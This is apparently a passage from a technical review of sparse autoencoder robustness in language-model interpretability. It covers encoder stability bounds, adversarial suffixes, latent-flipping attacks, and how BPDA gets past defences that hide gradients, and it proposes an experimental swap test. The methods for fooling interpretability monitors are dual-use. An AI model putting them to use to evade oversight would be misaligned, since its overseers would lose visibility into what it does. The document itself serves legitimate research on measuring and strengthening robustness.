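where z_min is the smallest active value.

For h with λ = 0.2, the L1 code is about (0.37, 0.39, 0), and the dot product of latent 3 with the leftover is 0.04. This is 0.16 below λ, which gives a radius of 0.08. The second limit is larger, at 0.23, so the support stays the same for any change to h shorter than 0.08, including the change to h′.

The guarantee is conservative, since latent 3 doesn't turn on until the activation has moved by 0.49. It can be made less conservative by raising the first limit from τ_s/2 to τ_s, because the leftover moves by at most ν. To see why, consider the set of vectors whose dot product with every direction is at most λ in absolute value. This set is convex, and the leftover is the point in it closest to h. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so the leftover moves no further than h does.

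Stability trades off against accuracy here. The gap can't be larger than λ, so the radius that Sulam and colleagues certify is at most λ/2. A larger λ allows a larger radius but also shrinks the active values further below their true strengths. As λ approaches zero, the code comes closer to exact reconstruction, but the certified radius shrinks to zero.

It may also be hard to get a useful guarantee for a real SAE. Computing η_s exactly is generally intractable, so Sulam and colleagues bound it using the overlaps between directions. The simplest bound is (s − 1)μ. If the coherence μ is 0.99, this bound exceeds 1 with only three active latents, and the second limit then gives no protection.

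Their own experiments tested classification. On synthetic data with 120 directions in 100 dimensions and a coherence of 0.054, a gradient attack changed no labels within the certified radius. On 200 images of handwritten digits, their certificates were about as strong as those from randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input. A label can stay the same even when many latents flip, so these results are only indirect evidence about the stability of supports.

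### Adding a quadratic penalty

Chaudhry and colleagues limit the code's sensitivity in a different way, by adding a penalty on its squared length:

minimize ½‖h − Dz‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢzᵢ + λ₂‖z‖², with z ≥ 0.

The combination of the two penalties is called an elastic net. The weights wᵢ adapt during training so that frequently used latents are penalized less, but the theorem treats them as fixed. It states that the best code satisfies

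‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖Δh‖ / (2√(2λ₂)).

The constant follows from comparing the optimality conditions for the two activations, which gives

‖DΔz‖² + 2λ₂‖Δz‖² ≤ ‖Δh‖ ‖DΔz‖.

The right side minus ‖DΔz‖² is at most ‖Δh‖²/4, whatever the value of ‖DΔz‖. So ‖Δz‖² is at most ‖Δh‖²/(8λ₂). Taking the square root gives the bound, which holds for any dictionary, even one with duplicate directions.

The language-model experiments use λ₂ = 0.0001, which makes the constant in the bound about 35. Every activation is scaled to length 1, and the bound allows an edit that moves an activation by 0.03, or 3% of its length, to move the code by more than 1.

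The penalty mostly matters for near-duplicate latents. On a fixed support, it reduces the sensitivity along a direction with singular value σ from 1/σ to σ/(σ² + 2λ₂). For two latents with an overlap of 0.99, the worst-case sensitivity falls only from 10 to 9.8. The sensitivity reaches its bound of 35 at an overlap of about 0.9998, where it would be about 71 without the penalty.

Limiting how far latent values can move doesn't prevent flips. A latent with a value of 0.01 is certain to stay on only if the activation moves by less than 0.0003. The theorem also describes the best code, but the SAE that Chaudhry and colleagues trained still has a one-pass ReLU encoder.

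They argue that the two are connected because a one-pass encoder can't follow a target that changes too steeply, so training leaves some latents dead, meaning they never turn on. Their results are consistent with this. On Llama 3.1 8B, with about 128 active latents, 80.3% of the latents in a TopK SAE were dead, compared with 39.3% in theirs. However, their SAE explained less of the variance, 0.469 compared with 0.656. The experiments don't show that the quadratic penalty makes latents more stable, because they didn't count flips and the two SAEs also differ in other ways.

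### Attacks on sparse coding networks

Before SAEs became common in language models, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) tested the robustness of iterative sparse coding on images in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*. They used the locally competitive algorithm, in which active units suppress others in proportion to their overlap. They placed it in front of a classifier and compared this combination with an ordinary feedforward network that had the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy.

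The attack changed each image step by step until the classifier was 90% confident in a randomly chosen wrong label. The test set had 10,000 images, either handwritten digits or small greyscale photographs. In all but one comparison, the average change needed to fool the network with sparse coding was larger. The advantage of sparse coding was smaller for photographs and for deeper classifiers.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of iterative inference. Paiton and colleagues trained the sparse coding layer without labels to reconstruct images, but trained the whole feedforward network to classify them, so some of the difference may come from what the first layer learned. They also measured the classifier's confidence and did not count how many units turned on or off.

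Their explanation is more useful for thinking about flips. When the input moves perpendicular to a unit's weights, the unit's response stays the same in a one-pass encoder but usually falls in the sparse coding network, because other units then account for more of the input. Likewise, in the counterexample, raising the second coordinate of h by 0.1 leaves the one-pass score of latent 1 at 0.80 but lowers its value in the minimum-L1 code from 0.49 to 0.42.

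Paiton and colleagues call this greater selectivity, and found that fewer natural image patches strongly activated such a unit than a linear unit with the same weights. Selectivity should make an SAE latent harder to turn on with unrelated content, but it should also allow a sideways change to turn the latent off even if its one-pass score stays the same.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) more recently tests a network built on dictionary learning. It also measures classification accuracy under attack, and it checks more carefully whether the attack was strong enough for a fair test.

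### Weak gradients can look like robustness

Most strong attacks use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. If the gradient is zero or misleading, the attack can fail even though a small damaging change exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that this had made several defences look stronger than they were.

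In matching pursuit, latent 3 is off at h and stays off under any sufficiently small change to h, so the gradient of its value is zero and doesn't help an attacker turn it on. Yet a change of just over 0.009 turns it on at a value of about 0.39.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* proposes a remedy called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network to get its output, but computes the gradient with a similar, smoother function in place of the layer that lacks a useful gradient. In the paper's experiments, using the substitute for the output as well made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective.

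*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) shows how much the choice of attack can matter when testing a defence, in this case one that randomly drops units from a network. A direct attack aimed at chosen wrong labels succeeded less than 50% of the time, even with more than 10,000 steps. Attacks designed for the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time on the defended one. BPDA, using gradients from the undefended network, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0.1%.

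*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers that run an optimization loop on each input and then classify the resulting parameters. They are the closest parallel to an iterative encoder. Standard attacks worked poorly against them, but BPDA lowered accuracy significantly, so much of the apparent robustness came from the gradient fading as it passes back through the loop.

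Iterative inference doesn't always hide gradients. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* compared its network's computed gradients with estimates made by slightly changing the input, and found negligible differences at every depth it tested. The network's accuracy also stayed about the same under BPDA, an attack designed to get around hidden gradients. The network uses soft thresholding, whose output changes continuously with its input, so the result may not carry over to greedy selection.

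Saiyed and colleagues inserted SAEs into language models and mainly tested adversarial suffixes (strings added to the end of a prompt) that they had designed for the original model. Fewer of these suffixes worked when the SAE allowed fewer active latents. The SAE also changed the gradients that guide the search for new suffixes. Suffixes designed without the SAE are a weak test of how well the model resists an attacker who knows the SAE is there.

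Even BPDA can miss the easiest attack on a greedy encoder. The natural substitute for matching pursuit is the one-pass score. To turn on latent 3 at h, an attacker following that score would push the activation along d₃ and have to move it by 0.49. The shorter move from h to h′ also turns on latent 3, but it lowers the latent's one-pass score from 0.170 to 0.157.

A fair comparison of flips should therefore include attacks that don't use gradients, such as trying the same large set of replacement tokens on both encoders. An experimenter could also test each encoder on the tokens that worked best against the other. If tokens chosen for the one-pass encoder flip more of the iterative encoder's latents than a gradient attack on the iterative encoder does, that gradient attack was too weak to show that the iterative encoder is robust.

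## Replacing the encoder on a fixed dictionary

A matching pursuit SAE and a one-pass SAE have different dictionaries as well as different encoders, because each learns its own directions in training. The swap test changes only the encoder. It keeps a trained SAE's decoder and replaces its encoder with an iterative method that finds a new code for each activation. If the new codes are much better, the problem was the old encoder. If they are about as bad, and a solver could have found good codes with the right directions, the problem is the dictionary.

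### Early swaps on language models

In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Lewis Smith ran this test on SAEs for a one-layer language model using gradient pursuit, an approximation to orthogonal matching pursuit that runs faster on GPUs. After choosing each latent, gradient pursuit takes one gradient step on the values of all the chosen latents instead of solving the least-squares problem exactly. With the same number of active latents, its codes preserved more of the model's performance than the SAE's own codes did. It did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so the result depended on the directions the SAE had learned.

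Smith also compared the two encoders' values for one interpretable latent, in an SAE with about 40 active latents. The values agreed closely when the latent was strongly active but were barely correlated when it was weakly active. If other latents behave the same way, the two encoders' values agree least for weakly active latents, which are also the most likely to flip.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, on much larger SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each activation, gradient pursuit could use as many latents as the SAE had used, around 60 on average. It reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5%. The part of the error that no linear map could predict from the activation hardly changed, so the paper suggests that gradient pursuit mainly fixed easy errors, such as latent values that were too low.

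The true features are unknown in both experiments, so a better reconstruction can't show that the solver turned on the right latents.

### A swap with known features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the swap test on synthetic data, where the correct code is known. They used between 50 and 10,000 features, with 10 active at a time, and gave each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1. A random matrix then compressed the features into fewer dimensions.

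The training data also left out some combinations of features. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. A solver doesn't depend on past combinations, so it should do about equally well on both sets.

The table gives the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between latents and true features. "Classical" dictionary learning here uses FISTA to find the codes.

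| Dictionary | Method of finding the code | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | FISTA | at least 0.95 on familiar combinations, at least 0.83 on withheld ones |
| Learned by the SAE | SAE's own encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA, starting from zero | about the same |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA, starting from the SAE's code | about the same |
| Learned by the classical method | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95 at smaller sizes, 0.3 with 10,000 features |

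FISTA succeeded at every size when it had the true directions, so the activations contained enough information to recover the features. With the SAE's directions it mostly failed, and the starting point made no difference after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex problem. The learned directions were often badly wrong, with an average cosine similarity to the true directions of only about 0.2–0.35 at 5,000 features.

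A solver can't correct a wrong direction in the dictionary. Suppose only feature j is active, at strength 1, and the SAE's direction for it has a cosine similarity of c with the true one. The best value for latent j is c, which leaves a remainder of length √(1 − c²). The remainder is 0.37 for c = 0.93 and 0.95 for c = 0.3. The solver will search for other latents to fit this remainder, although no other feature is active. A more accurate solver may fit the remainder better by turning on more false latents.

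The paper is inconsistent about whether the swap helped. The main text reports no meaningful improvement, but an appendix describes consistent gains, especially on withheld combinations. The sparsity penalty λ explains some of the difference. The main comparison used λ = 0.1, and raising it to about 0.5 gave better results for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. In one example with 5,000 features, FISTA then reached an MCC of 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the SAE's encoder, but this was still far below the 0.95 that FISTA reached with the true directions.

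### When a better encoder helps

TopK SAEs with 100 features were an exception. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and 90% were close, but only 49% of the latents the encoder turned on were correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report an MCC of 0.87 on withheld combinations when FISTA used this dictionary. In a separate experiment with 100 features, the TopK SAE's own codes reached only about 0.35–0.45. The two experiments may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that replacing the encoder can help a lot when the dictionary is nearly right.

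This fits O'Neill and colleagues' earlier finding that better inference improves the codes when the true dictionary is known. Fixing the encoder may help little until the dictionary is good enough.

A larger one-pass encoder is not a substitute for a solver. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder in their example with three features in two dimensions. The encoder's codes became nearly perfect for the pairs of features it had seen in training. On the pair withheld from training, it described every activation using a pair it had seen.

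### Where the wrong directions come from

More training data did not fix the SAEs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the training set size from 100 to 100,000 examples, with 100 features in 47 dimensions. The MCC of classical dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with only 1,000 examples. The TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35–0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

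The failures at larger sizes are harder to interpret because those experiments used only 5,000 training examples. When 10 of 10,000 features are active in each example, each feature appears in about five examples, always mixed with nine others, compared with about 500 examples when there are only 100 features. Classical dictionary learning also failed at the larger sizes, which could be due to a shortage of data. Vafaii and colleagues note that the public Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens, so these results provide little evidence about whether such SAEs have equally bad directions.

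Some of the synthetic SAEs were also unlike those that researchers use. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs turned on about 90% of their latents, when only 10% of the features were active. With 5,000 features, the TopK SAE turned on the correct number of latents, but only 3% were the right ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat this score as a measure of the encoder, but they used the decoder's directions to match latents to features. When those directions are wrong, the matching is unreliable, so a low score could be due to the encoder or the decoder.

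Even if the dictionary is at fault, encoder errors may have contributed to its flaws. Vafaii and colleagues point out that errors in the codes distort the signal that updates the dictionary in training, while a bad dictionary limits how good the codes can be. In the test with 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the TopK SAE's dictionary as the starting point for classical dictionary learning. The dictionary reached an MCC of 0.94 after 5 rounds of updates, compared with about 50 from a random start. The SAE had come close to a good dictionary, and training with a better solver closed most of the remaining gap. Replacing the encoder after training doesn't measure how much it damaged the dictionary during training.

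### What changes on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested classical dictionary learning on language models. They trained simple classifiers on its codes, on SAE codes and on the raw activations, using eight text-classification datasets.

| Model and number of latents | Raw activations | SAE codes | Classical dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 2,048 | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
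| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

The classical method's margins are small. On Pythia-70M, it beat the SAE by less than two texts in a thousand. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat the TopK SAE by about 12 in a thousand, and did so on all eight datasets. It beat the raw activations by less than two in a thousand.

These results don't isolate the encoder, because the classical method learned its own dictionary. They also don't test withheld combinations, since no public benchmark does this for concepts in ordinary text. A classifier can combine evidence from many latents, so its accuracy may stay the same even if many of them flip.

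*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to swapping the encoder on real activations. It compares three ways of computing the code. The SAE's encoder computes it in one pass, a semi-amortized method improves the encoder's output with a few steps of ISTA, and a non-amortized method solves for the code from scratch. All three use the same decoder, and the researchers adjusted λ so that about the same fraction of latents was active in each.

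A published summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* gives the figures below. "Splitting" measures how much better two latents detect a concept than one does, so a high value suggests that the SAE has divided the concept between latents. Lower is better in every column.

| SAE and encoding | Reconstruction error | Latents that never turn on | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
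| Pythia TopK, one pass | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia TopK, semi-amortized | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Gemma JumpReLU, one pass | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma JumpReLU, semi-amortized | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The fall in absorption on Gemma is the most relevant result for flips. Absorption can turn off a latent even in the best sparse code, but here it disappeared when only the encoding changed, which suggests the encoder was causing it. The Pythia result is less convincing because the starting normalized error, 1.499, was worse than the error from outputting the same vector every time.

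More accurate inference didn't keep improving the latents. In a BatchTopK SAE, going from 5 to 50 ISTA steps cut the reconstruction error from 0.477 to 0.046, but absorption rose slightly, from 0.110 to 0.121. The researchers also trained a one-pass alternative for Pythia that divides the latents into eight groups, each with its own encoder. It reconstructed activations less accurately than the semi-amortized method, with an error of 0.427, but had less splitting (0.013) and absorption (0.055). Vafaii and colleagues call the evidence for iterative inference on language models, including this paper's results, mixed.

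### When the right code is not unique

The swap test assumes that a dictionary has one best code for each activation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that this is false for some dictionaries. With these dictionaries, for any accurate sparse encoder, there is another that reconstructs the activations just as well but turns on different latents for some inputs. For example, if two latents have the same direction, an encoder can use either one. The theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs have such dictionaries.

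Learning the same dictionary in every training run therefore doesn't guarantee the same codes. The paper also cites earlier evidence that two SAEs with the same dictionary can give very different codes for the same data. If the new encoder in a swap test produces a different code from the old one, both codes may describe the activation equally well.

An experimenter can check for this problem. Checking the restricted isometry property for every combination of latents is infeasible, so the paper relaxes it to cover only combinations that appear in the data. If U is the union of the supports of two observed codes, D must roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only latents in U. If D instead shrinks one of these codes almost to zero, very different codes on U can give almost the same activation, and flips between them may be arbitrary.

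### Applying the swap test to flips

No published study appears to have run the swap test on inputs whose latents flipped, so we don't yet know how many adversarial flips come from the encoder. Li and colleagues attacked latents but didn't re-encode the activations with another method. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did replace the encoder, but they didn't count flips.

The test could start with the pairs of original and attacked prompts from Li and colleagues. The pairs should also include synonym swaps and random replacement words, to show whether adversarial flips differ from ordinary ones. For each pair, the experimenter would proceed as follows:

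1. Record the activations h and h′ and list the latents that flip under the SAE's own encoder.
2. Re-encode both activations with FISTA and with matching pursuit, using the same decoder and allowing only non-negative values.
3. Count how many of the original flips disappear and how many new ones appear.
4. Search for new attacks aimed at each iterative encoder.
5. Add the change in the activation to a run of the model on the original prompt, and measure how later layers respond.

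The encoders need similar sparsity for their flip counts to be comparable. The experimenter can use ordinary text to choose λ for FISTA and the number of steps for matching pursuit so that each method turns on about as many latents as the SAE. These settings, and any cutoff for very small values, should stay fixed for the altered prompts. Otherwise, a stricter cutoff could reduce the number of flips just by turning on fewer latents.

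A flip can also disappear because the new encoder leaves the latent off in both new codes, which doesn't mean the latent has become more stable. This could happen often, given how poorly the weak values agreed in the Google DeepMind comparison. The count should separate latents that stay on in both new codes from those that are off in both.

Testing only the latents that flipped under the old encoder also creates a selection effect that favors the new one. Suppose each encoder independently flips 20% of latents. Then 80% of the old encoder's flips will disappear under the new one, even though both encoders flip equally often. To correct for this, the experimenter can compare the total number of flips under each encoder and run the test in reverse, selecting latents that flipped under the new encoder and checking them under the old one.

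The attacks in step 4 matter because Li and colleagues chose their tokens to change the codes of one-pass encoders. An iterative encoder may resist those tokens and still be easy to attack with others. The test should use the same candidate tokens and the same amount of search for both encoders, and include some attacks that don't use gradients. Li and colleagues used a single GPU and expect more computing power to strengthen their attacks, so a larger search would test both encoders better.

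### Testing the response of later layers

For step 5, the experimenter could first add the whole difference Δh = h′ − h at the layer and token that the SAE encodes. If the output hardly changes, later layers are insensitive to the change that flipped the latents, at least at that token. The altered prompt may still affect the output through other tokens, which this intervention leaves unchanged.

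The next intervention would add only the part of Δh related to the flips. Let D_F contain the decoder directions of a group of flipped latents. If these directions are linearly independent, the part of Δh that lies in their span is

D_F(D_FᵀD_F)⁻¹D_FᵀΔh.

The inverse prevents double counting when the directions overlap. The experimenter can do this separately for flips that disappeared after the swap and those that remained. Each result needs the same comparison with random directions as the earlier single-latent test.

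The most likely explanations for each combination of results are:

| Flip after the swap | Response of later layers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Weak | The SAE's encoder made an error |
| Disappears | Strong | The encoder and the model both respond to interference that the solver removes |
| Remains | Strong | The feature changed, or interference in the model imitated a change |
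| Remains | Weak | The dictionary is wrong, the best code is unstable, or later layers ignore the feature |

The old encoder may be the better monitor when a flip disappears with the new encoder but later layers respond strongly. If the flip remains and later layers respond, the experimenter still has to use edits like the one to "Mesozoic" to decide whether the feature should have changed.

If a flip remains and later layers barely respond, the check from *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* can show whether near-duplicate directions are making the code unstable. Chaudhry and colleagues found such directions in real SAE dictionaries, so some flips may remain whichever encoder is used. If a flip disappears with FISTA but remains with matching pursuit, greedy selection is a more likely cause than the dictionary.

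Bolik and colleagues used another check for latents that turn off. They applied the same SAE to activations from earlier layers to see whether a lost latent had been active there. In the middle layers of Gemma models, typically about 50–80% of the latents lost when they added adjectives to a noun had been active earlier. If a latent was active earlier and still flips with the replacement encoder, the model may have represented the feature and then dropped or moved it.

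Attacks aimed at the iterative encoder help show how much of the flipping comes from one-pass encoding. If they flip as many latents as the original attacks flipped in the SAE, replacing the encoder has protected only against tokens chosen to attack the old one. If even strong attacks flip far fewer, replacing the encoder has made the latents more robust.

### A version with known directions

Because nobody knows the true directions in a language model, an experimenter should first run the protocol on synthetic activations, testing both the true dictionary and an SAE's dictionary with a one-pass encoder and with a solver. For the true dictionary, the experimenter can train the one-pass encoder with the decoder fixed, as O'Neill and colleagues did.

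The experimenter would change the feature strengths slightly and count the flips that don't match a real change in a feature. The difference between the two encoders on the true dictionary would measure the flips caused by one-pass encoding, and the difference between the two dictionaries with the solver would measure the flips caused by wrong directions. All four combinations of encoder and dictionary are necessary because the two effects may not be additive. The TopK results with 100 features suggest that a better encoder helps most when the dictionary is good.
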